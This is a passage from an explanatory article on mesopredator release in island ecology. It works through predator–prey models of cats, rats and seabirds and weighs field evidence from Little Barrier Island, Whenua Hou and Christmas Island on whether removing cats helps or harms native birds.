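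Because owners feed their pet cats, the number of cats does not fall when birds become scarce, and the cats can keep killing the last few birds. Rats with plenty of other food can do the same on an island.

The loss of birds in these patches has possible causes other than predation. Bolger (2002), in *Habitat Fragmentation Effects on Birds in Southern California*, contrasted the region's evidence with the top-down account and reported that several groups of insects and their relatives were scarcer near the edges of large habitat blocks. Sartain and Alberts, in *Habitat Fragmentation and Scrub-Specialist Birds*, resurveyed six of the patches and found that scrub birds had continued to disappear over 20 years, with fewer losses from larger patches. Habitat loss would produce that pattern with or without coyotes.

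### Two conditions for harm

Coyotes rarely eat scrub birds, so when coyotes disappear, the birds lose protection and are spared very little predation by coyotes. Cats on islands kill many birds, so the outcome of removing cats is harder to predict. The island case is an example of what ecologists call intraguild predation, in which two predators compete for the same prey and one also eats the other. (A guild is a group of species that live off the same resource.) Ringler, Russell and Le Corre (2015), in *Trophic roles of black rats and seabird impacts on tropical islands*, treat mesopredator release as a special case of intraguild predation that can follow the removal of the larger predator.

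Removing a larger predator harms the prey it shares with a smaller one only if two conditions hold. First, the larger predator must have been keeping the smaller one's numbers down, so that they rise once it is gone. Second, the smaller predator must then do more harm to the prey than both predators did together before. If rats increase but take few birds, for example, the birds can still benefit overall.

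Authors disagree on whether the definition of mesopredator release requires the shared prey to decline. Takimoto and Nishijima (2022), in *A simple theory for the mesopredator release effect*, apply the term only when they do. The wider definition covers any rise in the smaller predator that increases predation on the shared prey, even when the prey benefit overall.

Rogers and Heard (2000), in *The Mesopredator Release Hypothesis*, used food-web theory to work out where release is most likely. They listed three traits:

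- predators are efficient and keep their prey well below the numbers that food would support;
- few species feed at several levels of the food chain;
- there are few kinds of top predator, or all of them disappear together.

They thought North American land birds and their predators generally met these conditions. An island where cats are the only top predator meets the third condition, but cats that eat both rats and birds feed at two levels, which counts against the second.

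### A worked example

A small model shows how the two conditions combine. As in the model of Takimoto and Nishijima, managers set the number of cats, so cat numbers don't respond to the supply of prey. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model assumes that rats live entirely on other food and gain nothing from the birds they kill. The numbers are hypothetical.

Let *C*, *R* and *B* be the numbers of cats, rats and birds, and let the two prey populations grow at these yearly rates:

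growth per rat = 1 − 0.01*R* − 0.05*C*

growth per bird = 0.5 − 0.001*B* − 0.004*R* − 0.01*C*

The first number in each line is the growth rate when the population is small and has no predators. The second term is the effect of crowding, which would stop rats at 100 and birds at 500 if nothing ate them. Each cat lowers the growth rate of rats by 0.05 and that of birds by 0.01, and each rat lowers the growth rate of birds by 0.004. A population settles where its growth rate is zero, so

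*R* = (1 − 0.05*C*) / 0.01

*B* = (0.5 − 0.004*R* − 0.01*C*) / 0.001

With ten cats, the rat population settles at (1 − 0.5) / 0.01 = 50 and the bird population at (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1) / 0.001 = 200. The table compares these populations with three predictions for after a removal. Its last column repeats the calculation for cats that kill birds at a higher rate.

| Situation | Rats | Birds, if each cat's toll is 0.01 | Birds, if each cat's toll is 0.025 |
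|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cats present | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Cats removed, rats free to increase | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cats removed, rats held at 50 (the two-species model) | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Cats and rats both removed | 0 | 500 | 500 |

With rats held at 50, the two-species model predicts that removing the cats will increase the birds from 200 to 300. If the rats can respond to the loss of the cats, they double to 100 and the birds fall to 100. The birds decline because removing the ten cats adds 0.1 to their growth rate, but the 50 additional rats subtract 0.2.

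The birds increase before they decline, because only 50 rats are present just after the cats are removed. By the same equations, the bird population rises by about 5% over roughly a year, then falls as the number of rats grows. A survey in that first year would therefore make the eradication look successful.

### When cats protect birds

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Adding one cat has two effects on the birds' growth rate. It lowers the rate by the cat's own toll, and it raises the rate by the toll of the rats that the cat suppresses. Cats therefore protect birds when

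(predation per rat) × (rats suppressed per cat) > (predation per cat)

In the example, each cat lowers the rats' growth rate by 0.05, and each rat lowers it by 0.01 through crowding, so one more cat means 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 fewer rats. Those five rats would have lowered the birds' growth rate by 5 × 0.004 = 0.02, which is twice the cat's direct effect of 0.01. Dividing by the birds' crowding term of 0.001 converts these effects into numbers of birds. Each cat removes 10 birds directly and saves 20 by suppressing rats, for a net effect of +10. This calculation is an example of Higashi and Nakajima's sum over paths. Because every effect in this model is linear, the sum is exact even for removing all ten cats.

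If each cat's toll on birds is 0.025 instead of 0.01, it exceeds the 0.02 that the cat saves by suppressing rats. Ten cats then leave only 50 birds, and removing the cats doubles the bird population to 100. Rats increase as much as they did with the lower toll and kill more birds than they did when cats were present, so release in the wider sense still occurs even though the bird population grows. The two-species model now predicts the right direction but still overestimates the final bird population by a factor of three.

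How many rats a cat suppresses depends on how the rats live as well as on how well the cat hunts. Takimoto and Nishijima wrote the condition in terms of the rats' carrying capacity, the number that the island would support without cats. For cats to protect birds,

*K* > (*q* × *g*) / (*p* × *h*)

where *K* is the rats' carrying capacity, *g* is their growth rate when scarce, *h* is the toll of one cat on rats, *q* is the toll of one cat on birds, and *p* is the toll of one rat on birds. The example gives (0.01 × 1) / (0.004 × 0.05) = 50. The carrying capacity is 100, so cats protect birds. With the higher toll on birds, the threshold rises to 125 and they don't.

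If the island could feed only 40 rats, ten cats would hold them at 20, and removing the cats would increase the birds from 320 to 340, even with the cats' toll on birds at its original level. Fast breeding also weakens the cats' effect on rats, because births replace the rats they eat, much as Dowding and colleagues argued for rabbits on Macquarie. Doubling the rats' growth rate to 2, with the carrying capacity still at 100, would halve the number of rats each cat suppresses, to 2.5. Each cat's benefit to birds would then equal its toll, so removing the cats would not change the number of birds.

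Extra food for rats makes mesopredator release more likely if it raises the number of rats the island can support, but less likely if it mainly lets them breed faster or draws them away from nests. A manager who finds that rats have plenty of seeds and insects to eat does not yet know which effect is larger.

The full model of Takimoto and Nishijima lets the rat population grow by eating birds, which the worked example leaves out. The condition on carrying capacity stays the same. Solving their equations shows that this extra growth reduces the bird population by the same proportion with or without cats, as long as birds and rats both survive.

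Even when the condition holds, adding too many cats can reduce bird numbers. In the first version of the example, each extra cat raises the bird population by 10 until there are 20 cats, enough to eliminate the rats, and 300 birds. With no rats left to suppress, each additional cat only kills birds and reduces their population by 10, so 50 cats would leave none. Takimoto and Nishijima found the same rise and fall in their own model and warned that using more predators to exterminate rats would endanger the native prey.

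Their condition is easy to apply because the model is so simplified. It assumes that each predator kills in proportion to the number of prey, however full the predator is. It includes no other species, so it may overstate the risk in a rich community where other animals weaken the links between predators and prey. It also leaves out fear, although rats that hide from cats may raid fewer nests even if their numbers don't fall.

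### The first model of cats, rats and birds

Earlier models let the number of cats change too. The best known is by Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara (1999), in *Cats protecting birds*. Fan, Kuang and Feng (2005), in *Cats protecting birds revisited*, set out its three equations before criticising them. With the constants numbered and two fractions rearranged, they are:

d*B*/d*t* = *r*₁*B*(1 − *B*/*K*) − *η*₁*R* × *B*/(*S* + *B*) − *μ*₁*C* × *B*/(*B* + *R*)

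d*R*/d*t* = *r*₂*R*(1 − *R*/(*S*/*η*₂ + *B*/*η*₁)) − *μ*₂*C* × *R*/(*B* + *R*)

d*C*/d*t* = *r*₃*C*(1 − *C*/(*B*/*μ*₁ + *R*/*μ*₂))

Here d*B*/d*t* is the rate at which the number of birds changes, and likewise for rats and cats. The constants *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the three species' growth rates when food is plentiful.

The first term of the bird equation is growth up to a ceiling *K*, the number of birds the island can support. The second is predation by rats, where *η*₁ is the rate at which a rat would eat birds if it ate nothing else. *S* is the amount of other food available to rats, such as seeds, leaves and insects, so *B*/(*S* + *B*) is the share of birds in their food. When birds are scarce compared with other food, rats eat few of them. The third term is predation by cats at a rate set by *μ*₁. *B*/(*B* + *R*) is the share of birds among the cats' prey, so cats in the model mostly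 eat whichever of birds and rats is more common.

The rats also have a ceiling, but it depends on their food supply. *B*/*η*₁ is the number of rats that the birds can support, and *S*/*η*₂ is the number that the other food can support. The last term of the rat equation is predation by cats. The cat equation has no predation term because nothing eats the cats. Their ceiling, *B*/*μ*₁ + *R*/*μ*₂, rises when either prey becomes more abundant.

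The model includes both conditions for harm, since cats reduce the number of rats and rats can survive without birds. Fan and colleagues attribute three main results to Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara. A single predator, cat or rat, can be enough to exterminate the birds. With both present, all three species may coexist, or the cats and rats may persist after the birds have gone. The cats may also eliminate the rats but not the birds, and so can save birds that the rats would have exterminated. Courchamp and his co-authors therefore advised managers to study an island carefully before eradicating its cats. They also modelled control as an extra death rate for each predator, and gave a condition on the control effort under which mesopredator release follows.

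### What Fan, Kuang and Feng changed

Fan and colleagues found those conclusions plausible but thought the equations were flawed. They first objected to how the equations treat predation when one prey species is missing. Without birds, *R*/(*B* + *R*) equals 1 however many rats there are, so cats kill *μ*₂*C* rats. Each cat therefore kills as many rats when ten are left as when there are ten thousand, although the last ten would be much harder to find. The same problem arises for birds when rats are absent.

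They also objected that, in the original model, a cat's feeding rate depends on the mix of prey but not on how many other cats are hunting. Field and laboratory studies have often found that predators interfere with each other and catch less when crowded. A third objection was that the model produces no population cycles, though populations in disturbed ecosystems often rise and fall.

To repair this, Fan and colleagues worked out predation from how a predator spends its time, following a method of the ecologist C. S. Holling. A cat divides its time between searching, handling the birds it has caught, handling rats, and dealing with other cats. It catches prey only while searching. The more prey it handles and the more cats it meets, the less time it has to search, so its catch levels off. The same argument applies to rats, which divide their time between birds, other food and other rats.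 After grouping the constants, the model becomes:

d*B*/d*t* = *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*) − *a*₁*BR*/*F* − *a*₂*BC*/*G*

d*R*/d*t* = (*b*₁*B* + *b*₂)*R*/*F* − *mR* − *b*₃*RC*/*G*

d*C*/d*t* = (*c*₁*B* + *c*₂*R*)*C*/*G* − *nC*

with *F* = 1 + *δB* + *σR* and *G* = 1 + *αB* + *βR* + *γC*.

The terms *F* and *G* express the lost time. In *F*, *δB* is the time rats spend handling birds and *σR* is the time they lose to other rats. In *G*, *αB* and *βR* are the time cats spend handling birds and rats, and *γC* is the time they lose to other cats. The constants *a*₁, *a*₂ and *b*₃ set how fast each predator kills its prey, and *b*₁, *c*₁ and *c*₂ set how much its population grows from eating that prey. The rat population also grows at rate *b*₂ from other food, which stays constant. The death rates of rats and cats are *m* and *n*.

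As in the earlier model, all three species can coexist, though now either at steady numbers or in repeating cycles, and the birds can die out while cats and rats remain. But cats alone can no longer exterminate the birds. They eat only birds and rats in the new model, so on an island without rats they starve before they can kill every bird, and the birds recover. Rats alone can still exterminate the birds because they have other food. Real cats may be more dangerous than those in the model, since many islands also have rabbits or mice for them to eat, and a very small bird population can disappear by chance.

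### Severe and mild release

The earlier model had left open when release occurs without any control of the rats, and whether it can exterminate the prey. To answer this, Fan and colleagues distinguished two kinds of release. In severe release, the rats increase after managers suppress the cats and drive the birds extinct. In mild release, the rats do additional harm, but the birds survive at lower numbers. They concluded that severe release occurs if

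*m* < *b*₂(1 − *rσ*/*a*₁)

The criterion comes from asking whether the last few birds could recover on an island with rats but no cats. With so few birds, the rats live on other food, and their population settles where births equal deaths, *b*₂/(1 + *σR*) = *m*. The predation rate per bird is then *a*₁*R*/(1 + *σR*), which equals *a*₁(*b*₂ − *m*)/(*σb*₂). If this is greater than *r*, the birds' growth rate without predation, the last birds cannot replace their losses and the species dies out. Rearranging this inequality gives the criterion.

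Rats with a low death rate and plenty of other food are therefore the most dangerous to the birds. Interference among rats helps the birds because it limits how much rats can lower the birds' growth rate to *a*₁/*σ*, however many rats there are. If the bird population's growth rate when birds are scarce is higher than *a*₁/*σ*, severe release is impossible in this model.

In one of the paper's simulations, the formula gives a threshold of 0.4 and the rats' death rate is 0.38. The birds survive alongside cats and rats but die out when control eliminates the cats. In another, the threshold is 0.25 and the death rate is 0.3, so removing the cats reduces the bird population but does not wipe it out. Fan and colleagues also found cases above the threshold in which removing the cats increases the bird population. A death rate above the threshold therefore rules out extinction by the rats, but the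 bird population may still rise or fall.

The simpler worked example can also produce severe release if the cats are the same but the island can support 150 rats instead of 100. Ten cats would then keep the rats at 75, and there would be 100 birds. Without cats, the 150 rats would lower the birds' growth rate by 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 at which the birds can grow when they are few. Removing the cats would therefore wipe out the birds.

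Fan and colleagues' criterion shows that rats alone would wipe out the birds, but it includes no information about cats, so it cannot show that cats are currently preventing this. Below the threshold, the birds may already be dying out under both predators, or the cats may be too few to survive. Eradicating the cats causes the extinction only where the birds persist with the cats. Their advice to avoid controlling cats below the threshold is sound in that case, but where the birds are already doomed, their advice to control the rats is more useful.

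The mathematics behind the criterion also has limits. Fan and colleagues proved stability only for equilibria with at least one species missing, and only for populations that start close to them. The stability conditions for the equilibrium where birds, rats and cats coexist were too complex to present, so they relied on simulations. They chose the 16 constants in their full model to illustrate how the equations behave, rather than taking them from measurements on any island. They recommended that managers estimate these constants before choosing a strategy, which would take a lot of fieldwork on most islands. The simulations suggested that introducing cats might sometimes save birds from rats, but Fan and colleagues warned against doing this lightly because real ecosystems are much more complicated.

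All of these equations also treat eggs and breeding adults as the same. For long-lived seabirds, this may matter more than the form of the predation terms. *Intraguild predation and mesopredator release effect on long-lived prey* (2009) reports that once a model includes the birds' ages, the benefit of removing the larger predator outweighs the harm from additional smaller ones.

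## Field evidence, and why long-lived seabirds may gain anyway

The best-known field report of mesopredator release on an island comes from Little Barrier Island, or Hauturu, off northern New Zealand. Managers had removed its cats by 1980 and its Pacific rats in 2004, so ecologists could compare periods with both predators, with rats alone and with neither. The breeding success of Cook's petrel, a small seabird, fell after the cats were gone and rose sharply after the rats were gone. But breeding success is only one part of population growth, and a population can gain from the loss of cats even while more of its nests fail.

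### Three periods on Little Barrier Island

Cook's petrels weigh about 190 g, nest in burrows under the forest and lay one egg a season. Imber, West and Cooper (2003), in *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)*, estimated that more than 50,000 pairs bred on the island, the vast majority of them above 350 m. In November 1971 the researchers marked 50 burrows on the summit ridge, at about 700 m. They dug a shaft down to each nest chamber and covered it with a flat rock they could lift to check the nest.

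They measured breeding success as the number of fledglings (young birds ready to leave the nest) per usable burrow. This measure assumes that pairs occupy a similar share of the burrows each year, and that share was 86% in two consecutive seasons.

The rats were the last introduced predator on the island. In June and July 2004 the Department of Conservation dropped 55 tonnes of poison bait from helicopters, according to *Costs and benefits for biodiversity following rat and cat eradication* (2020). Rayner, Hauber and colleagues (2007), in *Spatial heterogeneity of mesopredator release within an oceanic island system*, compared breeding success before and after each eradication at two sites high on the island and one low down. They concluded that success fell after the cats were removed and rose after the rats were.

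When the paper came out, the NZ Herald reported its figures for the three periods. The table shows them beside the averages that Imber and colleagues had calculated four years earlier from the summit burrows and a second set of burrows at a similar height.

| Period | Introduced predators | Burrows that fledged a chick, 2007 study | Earlier averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Cats and rats | 32% | 33% (seven seasons, 1971–82) |
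| 1980 to 2004 | Rats only | 9% | Under 13% (five seasons, 1984–2003) |
| After 2004 | Neither | 59% | None |

Other accounts give different numbers. Te Ara's *Cook's petrel remains*, in New Zealand's online encyclopedia, puts breeding success at 70% in the first season after the rat eradication and 5% in previous years, and BirdLife International's *Cook's Petrel Pterodroma cookii* repeats both figures. The 70% is for one season, and a good season can easily exceed an average of several. The 5% matches the lowest entry in the earlier burrow records. Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats* claims that three times as many chicks died once the cats had gone. In the Herald's figures, the share of burrows that failed rose only from 68% to 91%, though the share that produced a chick fell by more than two-thirds.

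### What one island can establish

A comparison over time on one island has no control. Between 1971 and 2007, the weather, the supply of fish and squid, and the age of the breeding birds could all have changed along with the predators. The researchers also had to switch to different burrows because many of the original nest chambers had become inaccessible by the late 1990s.

Comparing high and low ground helps with this problem. In the 2002/03 season, with rats still on the island, 68% of 22 burrows at 60 m produced fledglings, compared with at most 9% of 55 burrows near the top. Birds from both places presumably feed in the same seas, so a food shortage at sea can't explain the gap. The rise after 2004 then points to rats, because managers had removed them. The NZ Herald reported little change in breeding success at low altitude across the three periods.

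Rats probably do more damage high on the island because they have less other food there. Rayner and colleagues suggested this, and Imber and colleagues had already suspected that rats on high ground eat more animal food. Rayner and colleagues still called it "puzzling" that the rats had so little effect lower down. The low site also doesn't represent the colony, since most of the petrels nest where the losses are heaviest.

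There is less evidence for the first step, in which the loss of cats allowed rats to increase. Imber and colleagues relied on an older diet study, which found that the island's cats ate mainly petrels in summer and mainly rats in August, when the petrels were away at sea. By eating rats through the winter, cats could have kept rat numbers down when the petrels began breeding. This is plausible, but the burrow records contain no rat counts from before and after 1980.

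The records do show heavier predation by rats. While cats were present, rats took 12.5% of eggs in one season and 32% in the next, and egg and chick losses together may have reached 40% and 64% of fertile eggs. In 2000/01 and 2002/03, rats ruined the breeding attempts of an estimated 70–90% of pairs that could otherwise have succeeded.

The timing fits mesopredator release less neatly. Breeding success was 35% in 1978/79, when the cat eradication was under way, and still 31% in 1981/82, after it had finished. The first low figure, at most 22%, comes from 1984/85. Rats breed fast enough to respond within a year, so if release alone were the cause, breeding success should have fallen sooner. The next record dates from 1997, and other things could have changed in between.

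Cat numbers also rose between 1971 and 1975, as the population recovered from a failed eradication attempt. If cats were protecting nests, breeding success should have risen too, but it fell from 40% to under 30%. Imber and colleagues acknowledged that this runs against the hypothesis, and attributed the fall to cats killing breeding adults and to poor feeding conditions at sea in 1973/74. Hungry parents left their eggs unattended about four times as often that season as in the season before, and rats ate every unattended egg. How many eggs rats take therefore depends on the parents' food supply as well as on the number of rats.

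Breeding success can even fall because the birds are doing well. When cats stop killing young adults, more inexperienced birds start to breed, and they tend to fail more often. Imber and colleagues thought this might have lowered the later figures. The Little Barrier study therefore gives strong evidence that rats were ruining most nests on high ground by 2004, but weaker evidence that removing the cats had caused it.

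### Why an adult is worth more than a chick

Cats kill adult petrels as well as chicks, while most rats can prey only on eggs and chicks. *Intraguild predation and mesopredator release effect on long-lived prey*, by James Russell and three colleagues, adds this difference to the kind of model that Courchamp, Fan and their co-authors used.

Russell and his colleagues divide the birds into fledglings, five yearly classes of juveniles and adults. The juveniles stay at sea, where neither cats nor rats can reach them. Most of the birds' vital rates come from a study of the Hawaiian dark-rumped petrel:

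- 90% of adults breed each year, and each pair lays one egg;
- 34% of the young die before they join the juveniles at sea;
- 20% of juveniles and 7% of adults die each year from causes other than the introduced predators.

A calculation with these rates shows how much each adult matters to the population. A hundred adults form 50 pairs, of which 45 breed each year. Without predators, 66% of their young survive to go to sea, and about 33% of those survive the five juvenile years, at 80% a year. That produces about 9.7 new adults a year (45 × 0.66 × 0.8⁵). Seven adults die each year, leaving a surplus of about 2.7.

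A predator that kills three extra adults a year out of the hundred cancels that surplus. A predator that takes only young has to kill more than eight of the 30 that would have gone to sea, because two-thirds of them would have died before breeding anyway. A drop of less than 3 percentage points in adult survival is enough to stop the population growing, while breeding success has to drop by almost 19 points, from 66% to about 47%.

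### What the age-structured model found

Cats in the model eat adult birds, fledglings, rats and skinks, with the skinks representing all their other food. Rats eat fledglings and vegetation. Each predator has a yearly rate for each kind of food, and takes that food in proportion to the food's share of everything available. The yearly rates for cats are 244 rats, 70 adult birds and 22 fledglings, and the rate for rats is 8 fledglings. The bird rates come from work on Barau's petrel on Réunion, and the rate for cats eating rats comes from a small Mediterranean island.

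As in the older models, food sets a ceiling on the number of predators. Food also limits the rats in one version of the model, while in the other the rats have ten times as much vegetation, so cats limit them instead. Each simulation introduces a pregnant cat to an island with rats and petrels, runs for 40 years, and then removes either 20% or 80% of the cats each year. The higher rate amounts to an eradication over about five years.

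After the cats were gone, rats increased strongly only where they had the extra food. Where food limited the rats, losing the cats barely changed their numbers. The petrels recovered after the eradication at about the same speed in both versions of the model, though they took around 500 years to reach a stable population. Removing 20% of the cats a year did not save the petrels. The results held when the researchers varied the birds' vital rates and the predation rates by 10% in either direction.

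Russell and colleagues therefore advised managers to remove cats from islands with declining long-lived seabirds without waiting for proof that rats will not increase. They still considered rat eradication important, especially for small seabirds. They limited their conclusion to long-lived species and called for more work on short-lived, fast-breeding birds, such as many small land birds. These birds depend much more on each year's eggs and chicks, so extra rats could harm them more than removing cats would help.

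Two features of the model make a good outcome likely from the start. First, its cats wipe out the petrels within 50 years of arriving, with or without rats, so almost any result of removing them is better than leaving them. Yet on Little Barrier a naturalist was already reporting cats among the petrels' predators in the 1880s, and tens of thousands of pairs were still breeding there a century later. Russell and colleagues recognised that birds coexist with both predators on real islands, and thought some defensive behaviour might explain it.

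The second feature is how the rats feed. Every 300 units of vegetation support one rat, and each rat eats 8 fledglings a year multiplied by the share of fledglings in its food. When fledglings are scarce compared with vegetation, as they are early in a recovery, a full population of rats kills them at a yearly rate of about 8/300, or just under 3%, however much vegetation there is. Ten times as much vegetation supports ten times as many rats, but each rat eats a tenth as many fledglings.

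On Little Barrier, rats were destroying most nests on the high ground. The simulations varied the model's rates by only 10%, so they do not test what happens when released rats destroy nearly every nest. Russell and colleagues allowed for such a case, writing that a drastic fall in the number of young birds joining the population would call for urgent action.

### How both studies can be right

Rayner and colleagues measured breeding success, while Russell and colleagues modelled population growth. Russell's team pointed out that without data on adult survival, nobody can calculate how the cat eradication affected the growth of the Little Barrier population. Their own birth and death rates can at least show how large the effect on adults would have to be.

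The table applies the calculation for a hundred adults to the Herald's three figures, treating each burrow as one breeding pair. It leaves out birds killed by cats.

| Breeding success | New adults a year | Natural deaths a year | Change a year, before any killing by cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (cats and rats) | 4.7 | 7 | −2.3 |
| 9% (rats only) | 1.3 | 7 | −5.7 |
| 59% (neither) | 8.7 | 7 | +1.7 |

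On these figures, the population lost 3.4 new adults a year for every hundred because of the extra nest failures after 1980. If cats had been killing more than that, removing them helped the petrels overall, even though breeding success fell by more than two-thirds.

They may well have been. In the summit burrows, cats killed 5 of 72 breeding adults in 1973/74 and none in the two seasons before, an average of just over 2% a season. But most of the petrels they caught were young birds that had not yet bred. In 1975/76, a count along 8 km of track found 156 Cook's petrels killed by cats. Scaling this up to the island's 50 km of track, and assuming four bodies off the track for each one on it, gives about 5,000 birds that season, or around 5 for every hundred breeders. Some of those birds would have died before breeding anyway, and the cats were killing petrels at close to their peak rate that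 season.

By the same arithmetic, the population would also shrink in the years with rats alone, because 9% breeding success is too low to sustain it even if cats kill no adults. The decline would be hard to see at first, because young petrels spend years at sea and the new breeders of the early 1980s had hatched while the cats were still there. Consistent with this, Imber and colleagues noticed that petrel numbers, which had been drifting down, rose for a time after the cat eradication as more young birds survived to breed, and then seemed to resume their decline. By 2003 the researchers feared that rats would eventually drive the colony to extinction.

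So removing the cats may have been better for the petrels than leaving the cats there, but still not enough to save the petrels. The calculation is rough because the model's birth and death rates describe petrels heavier than 300 g, and a smaller species may not live as long. The calculation also applies the losses on high ground to the whole colony.

Removing one predator can have quite different effects on two petrels on the same mountain. Imber (1987), in *Breeding Ecology and Conservation of the Black Petrel*, followed 22 burrows of the black petrel, the larger of the two. The number of birds associated with them fell from 39 in 1971–72 to 14 in 1976–77, mainly because of cats. By 1982–83, a few years after the cats were gone, the decline had stopped, although the rats remained.

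### Islands where rats stayed behind

The second Cook's petrel colony that Imber and colleagues studied is on Whenua Hou (Codfish Island), at the other end of New Zealand. The larger predator there was the weka, a flightless rail native to New Zealand and introduced to the island around 1900. The colony filled an estimated 20,000 burrows in 1934 and was close to extinction by 1982. Staff removed the weka between 1980 and 1984 but left the Pacific rats until 1998.

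In part of the lower study area, where about 26 petrels were breeding, predators killed 15 adults in two seasons. The researchers believed a single weka was responsible, and staff shot it in late 1984. The number of active burrows then began to grow, well before anyone removed the rats, and the colony probably held more than 1,000 pairs by 2003.

Burrow records from the years with rats help explain this recovery. Breeding success averaged 66% in the lower area, which is enough for growth by the calculation above, but only 32% in the higher area. After the rats had gone, breeding success rose to 77% in the higher area and changed little in the lower area. Imber and colleagues give no counts of rats, so we can't tell whether rats increased on Whenua Hou without weka. Still, a long-lived seabird recovered there with rats present once people had removed the predator that killed its adults.

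Rat damage also varied from year to year. In the higher area, breeding success averaged 7% in El Niño years and 52% in other years. The researchers suspected that El Niño weather reduced the rats' plant food, driving them to eat more eggs and chicks. In 2003, an El Niño season without rats, breeding succeeded in 88% of the burrows there. A manager who measured rat damage on Whenua Hou in a good year would have badly underestimated it.

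Results after cat eradications elsewhere are mostly favourable, although the studies are not clean tests. Russell and colleagues cite work on Isla Isabel, in Mexico, that found higher adult seabird survival after managers removed the cats but left the rats. On Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, cat predation on adult seabirds ended and five species returned to nest on the main island in small but growing numbers, according to *Eradication of feral cats from Ascension Island*. Breeding success there remained low compared with the same species elsewhere. The paper lists black rats, food supply and inexperienced parents as possible causes, much as on Little Barrier.

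Ascension and the Pacific atoll of Wake show why harmful release is hard to confirm or rule out. Researchers on both islands reported changes in rat behaviour or in the number of rats trapped after the cats had gone. But staff had been controlling rats at the same time, and trap catches are only an index of rat numbers. Seabirds gained overall on both islands. Russell and colleagues concluded in 2009 that nobody had yet done a proper test, which would measure rat density and the survival and breeding of the birds before and after a cat eradication.

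*Cat Gets Its Tern*, a case study of a cat preying on a tern colony, summarises earlier work on cat eradications. It reports that eradications have clearly helped seabirds, but that large increases in rats have held back recovery in some cases. Recovery that is held back but not reversed fits the pattern on Ascension, and on Macquarie Island, where petrels returned despite the rats.

### How many rats one cat is worth

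Managers cannot tell from these cases how large an increase in rats would be too large. Plein, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control*, worked out such a limit for the red-tailed tropicbirds of Christmas Island, where cat removal was already under way. They asked how many cats and rats the tropicbirds could withstand, and did not try to predict how many rats would follow cat removal.

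Their measure is the reproduction ratio, written *η*:

*η* = (young hatched this season that survive to breeding age) / (adults lost this season)

The population grows when the ratio is above 1, because the young more than replace the lost adults, and shrinks when it is below 1. The ratio reflects both kinds of harm, since cats increase the adult losses in the denominator and both predators reduce the number of young in the numerator. Counting only adults would not reveal nest failures until years later, when the missing young would have returned to breed.

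To estimate how many birds each predator eats, the researchers started from the energy it needs:

birds eaten per day = (energy needed per day × share of the diet) / (energy in one bird)

The same formula gives the number of eggs. With the paper's average values, a 3.25 kg cat needs about 1,880 kJ a day. If birds supply 38.2% of this, half from adults and half from chicks, the cat eats an adult about every three weeks and a chick about every eleven days, or 5.7 adults and 8.5 chicks in a season. A 132 g rat needs only about 177 kJ a day, with 4% from eggs and 2% from chicks. It eats about 0.15 eggs and 0.08 chicks in a season, so four rats together eat roughly one egg or chick.

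Adults again count for more than chicks, because some juveniles die before they can breed and it takes about 1.8 fledglings to replace one adult. The cat therefore takes the equivalent of 8.5 + (5.7 × 1.8), or about 19 chicks, and the rat takes the equivalent of about 0.23 chicks after allowing for eggs that would have failed anyway. Dividing the first by the second gives about 82 rats per cat.

Plein and colleagues call this ratio cat equivalence. They repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from a range around each estimate, and obtained a median of 77 and a 95% interval of 30 to 174. Removing one cat therefore helps the tropicbirds unless it leads to more than about 77 additional rats. (The paper's table of inputs gives adults and chicks 38.2% of the cat's diet each, which would double the ratio to about 165. The published median fits an even split much better.)

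The full limit combines both predators:

tolerable number of rats = critical number of rats − (cat equivalence × number of cats)

Without cats, the tropicbirds can withstand a median of 1,607 rats (interval 103 to 5,910) according to the abstract, although a later passage gives 1,407. Without rats, they can withstand about 21 cats (interval 2 to 82). At the median values, ten cats have the same effect on the tropicbirds as 770 rats, so the birds could withstand about 840 rats alongside ten cats.

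To protect these tropicbirds, each cat would therefore have to suppress more than about 77 rats. The study does not estimate how many rats a Christmas Island cat suppresses. Each cat on the Mediterranean island ate 244 rats a year, which is above even the top of the interval, but births would replace many of those rats.

Much of the diet information came from other islands. The share of birds in the cats' diet came from droppings collected on two Galápagos islands. The share of chicks in the rats' diet came from stomach contents on Stewart Island, in southern New Zealand. Birds made up 8% of the contents there and occurred in a quarter of the samples, and multiplying the two gives a share of 2%. The researchers found no figure for eggs, so they assumed that rats eat them twice as readily as chicks. Energy needs came from general equations for carnivores and rodents. The rats' weights and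 the estimate of 2,800 adult tropicbirds did come from Christmas Island.

The interval of 30 to 174 does not cover all the uncertainty in these choices. Where the researchers had no measure of variation, they assumed 20%, which is small for diet data from another ocean or a guess about eggs. The calculation also counts every bird in a cat's diet as a tropicbird, which probably overstates the harm cats do. It may understate the harm from rats, because it counts only what a rat needs to eat, and a rat can end a pair's breeding season by killing a chick and leaving most of it uneaten.

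The researchers suggested counting rats while removing cats, and starting rat control when the increase in rats approaches the limit. Rats are easier to count than tropicbirds on cliffs and in dense forest, and a rise in rats gives warning before the bird population falls. The count would have to focus on rats around the nests, because 1,607 rats spread over the island's 135 km² would be only one for every eight hectares, and many of them might never come near a tropicbird. A cautious manager could also use the lower figure of 30 rats per cat and begin rat control much sooner.

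## Other indirect pathways: shared predators, competitors, weeds and lost food

Mesopredator release is only one way an eradication can harm native species. The removed animal may also have been prey for a predator, competed with another pest, grazed down a weed, or provided a native species with food or shelter. Managers who see native birds decline after a removal need to know which pathway is responsible, because rat control will not help if rats are not the cause.

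| Pathway | Example, with the sign of each link | Effect of removing the first species, by this path alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpredation | Rabbit → (+) cat → (−) bird | Birds gain once cat numbers fall |
| Prey switching | Rat → (−) birds eaten by each stoat → (−) bird | Birds lose |
| Competitor release | Rat → (−) mouse → (−) bird | Birds lose |
| Weed release | Goat → (−) weed → (−) native plant | Native plants lose |
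| Lost food or shelter | Rabbit → (+) skua | Skuas lose |

### Hyperpredation: rabbits, cats and birds

Macquarie Island had its own parakeet, which remained plentiful for 70 years after people discovered the island and brought cats. It disappeared between 1881 and 1890. Taylor (1979), in *How the Macquarie Island Parakeet Became Extinct*, argued that the crucial change was the release of rabbits in 1879. The rabbits provided food for cats and introduced wekas, which increased greatly and presumably killed many more parakeets. The timing fits well, but Taylor inferred the heavier predation rather than measuring it.

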